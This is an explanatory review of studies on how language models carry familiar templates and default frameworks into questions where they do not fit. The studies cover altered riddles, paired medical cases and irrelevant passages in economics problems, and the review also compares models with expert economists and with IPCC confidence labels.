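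The other survey includes a group of statements that describe the world as alive and intentional, such as "Everything happens for a reason and on purpose." Models agreed with these statements less than people did. Training models to act as assistants may have caused the difference. Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range before this training and below that range afterwards, but Lopez-Sola and colleagues could make this comparison for only one model.

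These statements are only indirect evidence about *teleological explanation*, which explains a thing by the purpose it serves. A model can deny that the universe has a purpose and still say that a custom exists to hold a community together.

Some defaults are assumptions about what a thing is. In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Bard 14 questions. When asked what a human is, the chatbots treated a person as a biological individual. Bard described people as interconnected beings only after the researchers asked about non-Western philosophies. An assumption like this can favour one framework over another, since someone who already sees society as a collection of individuals will more easily explain it in terms of individuals weighing their options.

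In a small example, GPT-3.5 also defaulted to computer science when asked "What is an ontology?" It defined the term as a formal representation of knowledge, while the other three models began with the philosophical definition, the study of being. Both definitions are correct, so GPT-3.5's answer was not a mistake.

Stanford University's *To explore AI bias, researchers pose a question* describes a similar result with pictures. Haghighi asked ChatGPT for a picture of a tree and got a trunk and branches without roots. When she added that she was from Iran, she got a desert and stereotypical Iranian patterns, but still no roots. Roots appeared only when she wrote that everything in the world is connected. The news story calls the chatbot study a systematic analysis, but Haghighi and colleagues say it was not a systematic audit. They asked each chatbot each question only once, and all four systems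 are now several generations old. Their examples are useful for designing tests but can't show how often any model makes these assumptions.

### Are Bayesian and evolutionary defaults real?

None of these studies counted how often models use Bayes' theorem or natural selection when a question names neither, so both defaults are conjectures. The worldview survey comes closest for evolution. Every model accepted biological influences on human behaviour, a category that included "evolutionary drives", but every model also accepted upbringing and culture. The answers don't show which of these a model would mention first when asked why people give gifts.

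The evidence about Bayesian reasoning is just as indirect. Some of the models that Bini and colleagues tested were good at probability questions where Bayes' theorem gives the correct answer. But a model that can use the theorem on those questions wouldn't necessarily use it to reason about a court case.

Researchers could test the Bayesian default directly by asking models how a juror should weigh a DNA match against an alibi, without mentioning probability. Coders would count the answers recommending that the juror put a number on the alibi and combine it with the DNA evidence, then compare that rate with the rate among judges and trial lawyers. They should not count answers that only explain how rare the DNA profile is, because English courts accept evidence of that kind.

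To test for an evolutionary default, the questions could ask about customs such as gift-giving or human sacrifice, but coding the answers would need more care. "The ritual held the community together" explains a custom by its social function, as many sociologists would. It becomes an evolutionary explanation only with the added claim that natural selection favoured people inclined to such rituals, or that groups with the ritual outlasted groups without it. "People performed the ritual to please their gods" explains the custom by the participants' own purpose, as historians often do. If coders counted all three kinds of answer as evolutionary, they would find an evolutionary default in almost any model.

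## What makes a model reach for a familiar template that does not fit?

Studies of defaults show which framework a model tends to use, but not why it would keep using that framework on a question that calls for another. People make this mistake too, and psychologists call it the *Einstellung effect*. Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, describe it as how earlier experience can hurt someone's attempt at a new problem. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for it on puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which players sort sixteen words into four groups. In one puzzle, Churchill, Marx and Castro look like a group of historical figures, but Castro belongs with Canal Street and other gay districts. The models did significantly worse than expert human players. Later studies have tested newer models with stricter controls.

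### Luchins's jars

The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect by asking people to measure out water with three jars. Suppose the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solver fills the largest jar, then pours off enough to fill the first jar once and the smallest jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. Several more problems have the same solution. Then the solver gets jars of 23, 49 and 3, with a target of 20. The same method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but it is simpler to fill the first jar and pour off 3. People who have practised the long method tend to keep using it, while people who start with the later problems have no such habit. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the long method leaves 42, and only the short method works.

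Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, tried a similar experiment on GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, using sums instead of jars. In short problems such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, a solver can ignore the 7s and add 5 and 9. Longer ones such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ? require adding up the left side and subtracting 3. Practice on the longer problems mostly didn't make the models worse at the short ones, as it should have if it had created a habit. When they reasoned step by step, GPT-4o solved four of the six short problems with or without practice, and each Llama model solved one more with practice than without. The models took three steps where one would do, which Haq and colleagues interpret as a mental set, but practice can't have been the cause because they did this without it too.

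Practice seems to matter more when the problems are hard. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five open models of up to 32 billion parameters closely related worked examples before contest mathematics problems. One example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percent, and three lowered it by up to 35 percent. In one problem, people had to sit in a row of sixteen chairs so that nobody had neighbours on both sides. The worked example forbade adjacent pairs, and the model applied that stricter rule to the chairs, so no two people could sit together.

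Luchins could leave out the practice problems, but researchers can't remove what a model learned in training. Most tests therefore give the model two versions of each question, one that fits the usual template and one that doesn't.

### Riddles without a trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. How is this possible? The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes after Sunday. The original riddle is the control, because it has the same topic and almost the same wording as the altered one.

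Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, with extended reasoning switched off. A hundred adults each answered six questions, three of each kind. The table also shows how many of the original riddles each model could complete almost word for word when given the first 40 percent.

| | Riddles completed from memory | Original riddles answered correctly | Altered riddles answered correctly |
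|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| People | – | 50.5% | 80.5% |

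When riddles were altered to remove the trick, people did better but every model did worse. In 90.8 percent of their wrong answers to the altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. This resembles Luchins's last problem much more than his earlier ones, because the familiar method usually produced a wrong answer rather than a slow one.

The comparison with people is somewhat uneven because each participant saw plain questions mixed with real riddles and could learn during the session that some had no trick, whereas the models saw every question in a fresh conversation. Some altered riddles are also strange questions. The answer to "What do you call a fly with wings?" is "a fly", and a sensible person might think she had missed something. But these doubts apply equally to all nine models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86 percent of the altered riddles correctly.

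*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) suggests that the other models might have improved a little if they had reasoned at length. Tang asked eight models 100 everyday trick questions, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Many models recommend walking, as they might for any short trip, even though the car has to get there too. Extended reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 77.3 to 80.3 percent, the best score in the test, and GPT-5.4 from 70.7 to 74.0 percent. It helped most with questions about what people mean, but made answers to some other kinds of question worse. These questions have no matched plain versions, and Tang did not formally test people on them, so the scores don't show how much of the error comes from a familiar template.

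### The usual diagnosis

Doctors also learn patterns that fit most patients. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. In one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden, stabbing chest pain and shortness of breath, and a relative of his has had a collapsed lung. In the control case, he has had a collapsed lung himself, and the right diagnosis is another one. In the altered case, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, which points to a clot in the lung. The two cases are otherwise identical.

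Chen and colleagues measured the *bias trap rate*, which is how often a model that got the control case right gave the same diagnosis for the altered case. It was 60.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 51.9 percent for GPT-5 and 43.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates exclude pairs where the model got the control case wrong, which were almost half of all pairs even for the best models. The next table starts from 100 pairs instead.

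| Of every 100 pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control case right | 54 | 54 | 42 |
| – and altered case right | 11 | 16 | 12 |
| – but same diagnosis for the altered case | 33 | 28 | 18 |
| – but some other wrong diagnosis | 10 | 10 | 12 |

All three models kept the old diagnosis more often than they reached the new one. They also kept it more often than they made any other mistake, as we would expect from habit but not from random error. In more than 35 percent of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning never mentioned the decisive evidence. In the rest, its reasoning mentioned the evidence but either analyzed it too little or explained it away.

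Chen and colleagues argue that more capable models have stronger habits and so are easier to trap, but the figures support this only weakly. GPT-5 had a higher trap rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but also got both items right in more pairs. Across all the models, size did not correlate meaningfully with robustness.

The test works only if altering a case changes its correct answer. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1 percent valid. Even so, a doctor who saw the young man with chest pain might consider both diagnoses until she had a scan, whereas the models had to choose one. Chen and colleagues compared models with one another, so their results don't show how often doctors would make the same mistakes.

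### An irrelevant passage

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) uses a benchmark called GERB, which has 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with and without a passage that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer. Akimitsu keeps the problems private to keep developers from training models on them, so the example here is invented and much easier. A monopolist can sell Q units at a price of 100 − Q dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. What price should it charge? It earns the most by selling 40 units at $60. The second version adds that the firm paid $2 million for its factory last year. That money is gone whatever the firm charges, so the answer is still $60, but a solver might try to recover the cost through the price.

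Thirty-eight models answered every version five times. They were right 58.7 percent of the time without the passage, and adding it lowered their accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. Every model did worse with the passage except Claude Sonnet 4, which improved by 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

Models that reason at length by default were more accurate overall, but with the passage present their accuracy fell about as much, from 66.5 to 55.1 percent, compared with a fall from 44.3 to 30.4 percent for models without a reasoning mode. The passage also made models without a reasoning mode a little more likely to repeat the same answer, right or wrong, while the reasoning models varied theirs a little more. Almost all the models' explanations still looked complete, and the final answer followed from the reasoning about as often as without the passage. A reader checking only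 for gaps or contradictions would miss most of the errors that came with the passage.

In separate conversations, the models rated each problem's difficulty without solving it, and they rated the versions with the passage 0.18 points easier on a ten-point scale. A difference that large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time, so it is weak evidence that the passage made the problems seem easier. A difficulty rating also isn't the same as confidence in a particular answer.

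The passage reduced accuracy most on problems that the models had rated easy in their original form. The drop was 17.6 points in the easiest quarter and 6.1 points in the hardest. But the models had never solved 42 percent of the problems in the hardest quarter, even without the passage, so accuracy on those could not fall.

GERB is weaker evidence of a misplaced template than the riddles or the medical cases. Nobody recorded which method led to each wrong answer, so the models may have recalled a familiar problem or lost track of the relevant facts. Akimitsu also did not compare the misleading passages with harmless ones of the same length, so some of the drop in accuracy could come from having more text to read.

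### Familiar pairings in the training text

A model might misuse a template because its training text often paired a certain kind of question with a certain kind of answer. The riddle study offers the most direct evidence for this. Models that could complete more of the original riddles from memory also solved more of them. When a model's recall of a particular riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the original were 43 percent higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24 percent lower. Remembering the old answer would produce these opposite effects, but a general lack of ability would not.

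Memorizing a riddle doesn't make the mistake inevitable, however. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each complete 43 percent of the riddles from memory, yet Gemini did more than twice as well on the altered ones. Something else, perhaps a difference in training, must help a model avoid giving a remembered answer that no longer fits.

The other tests give indirect support. Chen and colleagues found that models often missed diseases such as a clot in the lung or early HIV infection, whose symptoms overlap with those of common conditions such as flu or anxiety. They suggest that the models had learned to link general symptoms with the most likely disease. In *BrainBench*, models did best on questions about rapid growth, with an average score of 95 percent. Tang suggests that models have seen many classic puzzles of that kind. Neither study measured how often the training text contained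 these pairings. A direct test would be to train several copies of a small model on texts that differ only in how often a riddle appears with its answer.

Frameworks could work the same way. If most of a model's training text about why people do things mentions incentives, the model might give an economic explanation for an old custom even if historians prefer another. In the Islamic finance study, single words in a question strongly affected which set of rules a model used.

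### Later training on mathematics

The habit might also come from the later stage of training, when developers reward a model for correct answers. Mathematics and programming suit this stage because a computer can check the answers. A model rewarded for thousands of mathematical solutions might start treating legal or historical questions as calculations.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested whether the benefits of such training reach other fields by comparing 18 open models with the same models before this training. Those trained on mathematics, programming or both improved by an average of 11.1 percentage points in mathematics and 5.8 points in programming, but lost 0.3 points on questions that depend more on knowledge, in areas such as law, medicine and finance.

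These models differed in many other ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a small model with 1.5 billion weights on 40,000 problems each. They trained one copy on mathematics, one on programming and one on knowledge questions from many subjects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests.

| Test | Before training | After mathematics | After programming | After knowledge questions |
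|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| Medical research (PubMedQA) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| Finance (FinBen) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the gains don't transfer to fields with different patterns of reasoning. The table gives little support for the stronger claim that models wrongly apply a mathematical template in those fields. Training on mathematics left the law score almost unchanged. It lowered the finance score by 7.3 points, but training on knowledge questions lowered it by 10.6, so a mathematical template can't fully explain the drop.

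They also compared the steps of reasoning that different fields call for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked through 1,470 of the test questions, and GPT-4o labelled each step of its reasoning as, for example, planning, setting up the problem, carrying out an operation or checking the result. Planning was more common in mathematics and programming, and setting up was more common in knowledge questions. To compare two fields, Hu and colleagues used the Jeffreys divergence:

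divergence = sum of (p − q) × ln(p / q) over all kinds of step

Here p and q are the shares of one kind of step in the two fields, and the divergence is 0 when both fields have the same mixture of steps. If planning made up 20 percent of the steps in one field and 10 percent in another, and all other steps counted as one kind, the divergence would be about 0.08. The measured divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge questions, and 0.69 between programming and knowledge questions. By this measure, mathematics is closer to knowledge questions than programming is.

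The labels are too general to reveal a framework, since comparing the costs of a law and tracing its religious origins could both count as carrying out an operation. The steps also came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no part in the training experiment. Its mix of steps changed with the field, which is the opposite of forcing one template on every question.

Ge and colleagues' study of gambles and Samway and colleagues' study of moral dilemmas provide better evidence for this second cause. In these studies, training in mathematics or long reasoning seemed to change the models' choices or reasons, not only their scores. But neither study tested a framework in a field whose experts reject it.

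### Is the usual answer a reasonable guess?

The models in these tests don't check whether the question in front of them needs a trick. Someone could object that it is rational to look for a trick if nearly every question that sounds like a riddle has one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that it makes no difference whether we call this pattern matching or rational inference from wording, because the models skip the check either way.

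Bayesian updating shows where the objection goes wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that 98 of every 100 questions that sound like riddles have a trick, which gives odds of 49 to 1 in favor of a trick. The solver then reads that the cowboy left on Monday after one night. If that detail is a thousand times more likely in a plain question than in a riddle, the odds become about 20 to 1 against a trick. The riddle-like wording justifies guessing a trick at first, but sticking to that guess means ignoring the rest of the question.

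The objection is stronger if the model thinks the user made a mistake. A person who types a famous riddle with one word wrong probably wants the famous answer, and a helpful assistant might supply it. Researchers could test this by telling the model that the wording is exactly as intended. If the model then answered the riddle as written, it had been correcting what it took to be a mistake. If it still gave the famous answer, the habit would be harder to defend.

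A similar excuse might apply to GERB, since exam questions seldom include unnecessary facts. The pupils who added sheep and goats to find the captain's age may have relied on the same expectation. This excuse is weaker for the medical cases. Chen and colleagues started from cases in which the two competing diagnoses were almost equally likely, then replaced the evidence that favoured the original diagnosis, so a model that weighed the evidence properly should have changed its diagnosis.

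Carry-over can be unwarranted even when the model's guess was reasonable. Economic explanations of a custom might be the most common ones in the model's training text, but giving one without comment would still mislead the reader if most historians reject it.

### From one field to another

Almost all of these mistakes happen within a single field. The models confuse one disease with another, or make errors within microeconomics. The trick questions don't belong to any academic field. The tests therefore support the idea that a familiar cue brings out a familiar method and the model fails to check whether it fits. This could cause carry-over between fields, but the tests don't measure how often that happens. They also predate the strongest current models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on the altered riddles shows how much models of the same generation can differ.

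Researchers could use the same paired design to test for carry-over. They might ask why medieval nobles sold land to monasteries, and then why they gave land to monasteries. Historians would probably accept an economic explanation of the sales more readily than one of the gifts. A panel of historians would have to confirm this, because some may see the gifts as payment for prayers. If the historians' explanations changed much more between the two questions than the model's did, that would suggest the model was responding to the familiar wording and not to the difference that mattered to the historians.

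## How do models answer when experts disagree?

The riddles and medical cases each had one right answer, but experts disagree on many questions. Suppose 20 economists vote on the claim that a higher minimum wage would eliminate many jobs in a certain state. Nine agree, seven are uncertain and four disagree. One model replies "agree" and gives its confidence as 9 out of 10. Another replies that economists are divided, with more agreeing than disagreeing. If a test treats the most common vote as correct, the first model gets full marks. The second model describes the field better but gets no credit because it didn't pick an answer.

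### Fifteen models and 179 economists

The Kent Clark Center's polls of leading economists allow models to be compared with real experts. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) collected 45,983 answers that 179 economists gave to 885 propositions between 2011 and January 2026. The economists could strongly agree, agree, be uncertain, disagree, strongly disagree or give no opinion, and most also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Gürdal and Torul put the same propositions to 15 models, three each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. The newest included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though stronger models now exist. They asked each model to answer as an expert academic economist, choose one of the five answers, justify it in one or two sentences and state its confidence.

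A model's accuracy in this study is the share of propositions on which it chose the economists' most common answer. Gemini 3.0 Flash did best, with 64.6 percent, and Grok 4.1 did worst, with 45.2 percent. Most misses were small. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, matched the most common answer on 58.9 percent of propositions but was within one step of it on 96.6 percent.

The next table shows how often economists and models gave each answer. It leaves out the 17.9 percent of cases in which economists gave no opinion, because the models did not have that option.

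| | Economists | All 15 models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 16.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Agree | 40.6% | 59.9% | 49.5% | 48.6% |
| Uncertain | 25.6% | 12.5% | 32.9% | 0.7% |
| Disagree | 14.1% | 24.8% | 15.9% | 43.7% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.8% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 7.0% |
| Mean confidence (out of 10) | 5.78 | 7.47 | 6.49 | 8.41 |

The models almost never strongly agreed with anything, yet they reported more confidence than the economists. Their chosen answers therefore make them look more cautious than their confidence ratings do. Individual models also varied widely around the averages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "uncertain" more often than the economists did, while Grok 4.1 hardly ever chose it.

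Models did worse where economists were more divided. Gürdal and Torul measured division by the standard deviation of the economists' votes, which is roughly how far a typical vote lies from the average. When the standard deviation was one step larger, the models' answers were on average 0.43 steps further from the most common vote. The models also did worse on more recent propositions, but this trend shrank by about 74 percent and was no longer distinguishable from zero once Gürdal and Torul accounted for how divided and uncertain the economists were. Some models may still have benefited from remembering their training data. Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors rose sharply on propositions published after its training data ended, though Claude 3 Haiku's did not.

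Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because on a divided question a model can lose marks for giving an answer that many experts share. In the minimum-wage example, "uncertain" counts as a miss even though seven of the 20 economists gave that answer. If two of the nine who agreed had answered "uncertain" instead, it would have been the correct answer. Disagreement, uncertainty and the year together accounted for only about 9 percent of the variation in the models' errors.

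The models' confidence is better evidence of whether they detect a dispute. When the standard deviation of the experts' votes rose by one step, a large difference on a five-step scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its confidence by 2.5 points out of 10 and Grok 4.1 by only 0.7. On some groups of related propositions, especially in finance and macroeconomics, the models matched the most common vote less than 40 percent of the time, yet their confidence stayed high.

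Even so, 13 of the 15 models were better calibrated than the economists by the study's measure, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 6 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 39 for Grok 4.1 and 22 for the economists. Gürdal and Torul explain that the models do well on settled questions, which dominate the average. The comparison is also unfair to the economists because it scores each of them against the majority, so an economist who holds a minority view with good reason counts as overconfident. The most confident economists matched the majority less often than moderately confident ones, but they weren't necessarily wrong about the economy.

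Gürdal and Torul used only one prompt, so they could not test whether another wording would change the results. Their prompt also required every model to pick a side or answer "uncertain", so a split of nine to seven to four among economists could not appear in a model's answer, except perhaps in its two sentences of reasons.

A panel of models would make economists look more united than they are. Two models gave the same answer 69.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 percent for two economists. On the most disputed third of the propositions, the figures were 61.0 and 31.2 percent. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same one. Some of this agreement comes from how models use the scale, since two models that favour a policy will both answer "agree" where two economists might split between "agree" and "strongly agree". But the models' votes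 also correlated more closely (0.65, against 0.37 for the economists), which is harder to explain by their use of the scale.

### Turning written reasons into a position

Because the models avoided the ends of the scale, Gürdal and Torul also estimated each model's position from its written reasons. They did this in three steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five reference statements for each proposition. Each statement justified one of the five possible answers.
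2. Another model converted these statements, and the reasons from the 15 tested models, into *embeddings*. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. Gürdal and Torul measured how similar a model's reasons were to each reference statement, and converted the five similarities into probabilities.

The formula for the last step is

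probability of answer k = exp(similarity to k / 0.01) / sum of exp(similarity / 0.01) over all five answers

Suppose a model's reasons have a similarity of 0.80 to the statement for "agree", 0.79 to "strongly agree", 0.77 to "uncertain", 0.72 to "disagree" and 0.70 to "strongly disagree". The probabilities are then about 71 percent for "agree", 26 percent for "strongly agree", 4 percent for "uncertain" and almost zero for the other two. Numbering the answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and averaging them by probability gives a position of 4.2. Because the similarities are divided by 0.01, a gap of 0.01 between two answers makes one 2.7 times as probable as the other.

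This method gave the models' reasons an average probability of 22.3 percent for "strongly agree" and 13.9 percent for "strongly disagree". Gürdal and Torul conclude that models reason with more conviction than their votes show, most plausibly because training on human feedback pushes the votes towards neutral answers.

The extreme positions could also be measurement errors. The position estimated from a model's reasons matched the economists' most common vote at most 38.3 percent of the time, far less often than most models' votes did. It also differed from the model's own vote by 0.63 to 0.86 steps on average. A noisy method would scatter positions towards both ends of the scale even if the reasons were mild. The study compared the models' reasons only with economists' votes. Researchers could check for this error by applying the method to economists' written reasons and seeing whether those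 look equally extreme.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the reference statements and also took the test, which Gürdal and Torul list as a limitation. Its reasons may resemble the statements partly because it wrote both. Of all 15 models, it had the smallest gap between its votes and its estimated positions. This advantage could explain the small gap, but so could clear explanations of its votes.

### Do the models lean left or right?

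Economists sometimes divide their American colleagues into a "freshwater" tradition, which trusts markets, and a "saltwater" tradition, which sees more need for government intervention. Gürdal and Torul classified economists at Chicago and the Hoover Institution as freshwater and those at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as saltwater. Among economists who had voted on the same proposition, 13 of the 15 models were significantly more likely to match a freshwater economist than one from neither group. Gürdal and Torul call this a freshwater bias.

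Most of the leading models also matched saltwater economists more often than economists from neither group, so that comparison doesn't show that the models prefer the market side. Comparing the freshwater and saltwater advantages directly gives weaker evidence of a preference. The freshwater advantage was larger in 10 of the 15 models, and a fair coin tossed 15 times lands heads at least 10 times in about 15 percent of cases. Both advantages were also modest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a freshwater advantage of 3.8 percentage points and a saltwater advantage of 1.9, while GPT-5.2 had 1.8 and 1.9. In addition, an economist's employer is only a rough guide to her opinions.

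The models' written reasons leaned the opposite way from their votes. Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imagine how Daron Acemoglu of MIT and John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution would justify their answers to each proposition. On the 346 propositions where the two imagined economists were at least two steps apart, the reasons from 14 of the 15 models were closer to the imagined Acemoglu's. Gürdal and Torul suggest that models may reason like saltwater economists but vote like freshwater ones. The evidence for this depends on Claude's impression of the two economists and on the same uncertain method of turning reasons into positions.

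*Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) also found a lean to the left, using a different method. Chupilkin had GPT-4o mini play a minister or central banker and rate a proposed policy from 0 to 100. Each proposal came with seven predictions, such as whether inflation would reach 5 percent or stay near 2 percent. Each prediction had two versions, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and he ran each combination 100 times for each of five policies. The table shows how much each prediction changed the rating on average.

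| Prediction | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | −15.9 |
| More environmental harm | −14.5 |
| More inequality | −14.3 |
| Higher risk of bank stress | −12.7 |
| Higher public debt | −9.0 |
| Higher inflation | −7.1 |
| Faster growth | +2.9 |

The figure for growth is misleading because the slower forecast was still half a percentage point above the baseline, so both forecasts were good news. In a revised version from December 2025, Chupilkin reports that most models strongly preferred high growth, low unemployment and low inequality to low inflation and low debt. The revised results therefore still show a preference for low unemployment and low inequality, but they contradict the idea that models care little about growth.

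Whether these preferences count as left-leaning depends partly on the size of the changes. There is no obvious way to tell whether 5 percent inflation instead of 2 percent is as bad as the rise in inequality that Chupilkin chose. He also didn't give the same task to economists, who might weigh unemployment just as heavily.

The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Most of the propositions in *Silicon Experts* are about what is true, such as what effect a policy has. Chupilkin told the models what the effects were and measured how much weight they gave each one. Someone can believe that markets usually work well and still care more about unemployment than about inflation. Values seem to make agreement harder, since all 15 models in *Silicon Experts* matched economists less often on propositions about what governments should do than on the others. The difference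 ranged from 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points.

### When a field labels its own doubts

Researchers have to infer from economists' votes how settled a question is, but climate scientists often state it. In reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), they label many findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. For *CLIMATEX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 of these statements. In June 2023, they removed the labels from 300 statements and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Cohere's Command-XL to supply them.

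The table shows the average answer for each group of statements, with the labels scored from 0 for low confidence to 3 for very high. Both models saw four labelled examples first. Three college-educated volunteers who were not scientists did the same task.

| IPCC label | GPT-4 | Command-XL | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0) | 1.06 | 1.82 | 1.46 |
| Medium (1) | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| High (2) | 1.88 | 2.36 | 1.89 |
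| Very high (3) | 1.98 | 2.55 | 1.88 |

GPT-4 gave the right label 47 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the volunteers. It correctly labelled only five of the 50 low-confidence statements. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that all three models were consistently overconfident about statements the IPCC had labelled low or medium confidence.

GPT-4, however, also rated the best-supported statements too low. Anyone who can't tell the statements apart and guesses near the middle will rate the weakly supported ones too high and the well-supported ones too low, as the volunteers did. Averaged over all the statements, GPT-4's ratings were only 0.08 too high, compared with 0.68 for Command-XL, so the charge of overconfidence fits Command-XL much better.

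GPT-4 distinguished the labels better in the IPCC's report on physical climate science than in the two later reports. The IPCC released that report before GPT-3.5's training data ended, so GPT-4 may have memorized it, but the reports also cover different subjects, which could explain the difference. All three models are now several generations old, so these figures mainly show how older models performed.

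The test is still useful, with two cautions. First, the models were predicting what the IPCC had written, and a model that correctly labels a claim as doubtful may still state it to a user without qualification. Second, the labels combine the strength of the evidence with the degree of agreement, so low confidence doesn't necessarily mean that experts disagree. For example, the IPCC has low confidence in long-term trends in how often tropical cyclones occur, but climate scientists could all agree that the records are too poor to show a trend.

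### Telling the reader about a dispute

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measured whether models report disagreement when it is in front of them. Their method splits a model's answer into separate claims and checks each claim against each document that the model received. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The first of their two scores is the share of claims in conflict. The second averages, over all the claims,

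contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

Suppose a user asks whether everyone should be vaccinated, and the model receives four documents. Two recommend vaccination and two describe exceptions, such as severe allergies. The claim "everyone should be vaccinated" has two documents for it and two against, so its ratio is 0.5. The claim "most people should be vaccinated, but some with severe allergies should not" has a ratio of 0, because every document supports at least part of it. A model therefore gets a lower, better score when it qualifies its claims.

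Liu and colleagues took 100 disputed questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and gave three models web pages that took different sides. The models then wrote a three-paragraph report on the main subject of each question. The table shows the average share of claims in conflict.

| Instruction | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Nano | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a report | 51.3% | 52.7% | 53.9% |
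| – and hedge where sources conflict | 50.4% | 51.0% | 52.0% |
| – and follow detailed rules on hedging and naming sources | 50.2% | 51.2% | 55.8% |

Asking for balance barely helped, and the detailed rules made Qwen3 worse. The scoring method may be part of the reason. A careful writer might report that one page recommends infinite scrolling and another advises against it. The method can split that sentence in two and count each half as a one-sided claim, even though the reader has learned about both sides. Liu and colleagues suspect this happened and describe their results as suggestive. People would have to read the reports to find out how many were really one-sided.

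In another experiment, Liu and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, then pointed out the conflicts between their answers and their sources. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 89.0 percent. A general instruction to consider the evidence raised it only to 86.8 percent, so identifying particular conflicts helped. But one model, asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, correctly answered that only importing and selling it are. When told that several of its sources disagreed, it switched to the wrong answer.

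That mistake shows the risk of counting each document as a vote. The score gives a conspiracy website the same weight as a medical authority, and ten pages may all repeat one source. To represent expert disagreement well, a model needs information about how many experts hold each view, which a handful of search results can't provide.

### Ideas for fields with rival theories

Disagreement within a field might also affect how good a model's research ideas are. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted the research puzzle from each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and removed the authors' own hypotheses. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses to solve the puzzles. The preprints' authors each rated five hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true.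 The 5,259 scientists who took part provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

Social scientists gave the lowest ratings on all three scales, though the differences between fields were small. Bao and colleagues suggest that models struggle in the social sciences because these fields have many competing theories, so a model that has learned to reproduce the most typical idea has no single one to choose. They call this an interpretation rather than a precise finding.

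Bao and colleagues also found evidence against two other explanations. One was that models had seen too little social science in training, which would make its vocabulary rare in training text. But a sample from Dolma, an open collection of training text, contained 71 percent of the three-word phrases from the social-science puzzles, compared with 66 percent for biology and 65 percent for chemistry. The other was that models had proposed ideas that everybody already believes. Social scientists would then have rated the ideas as probable, but they rated them as improbable.

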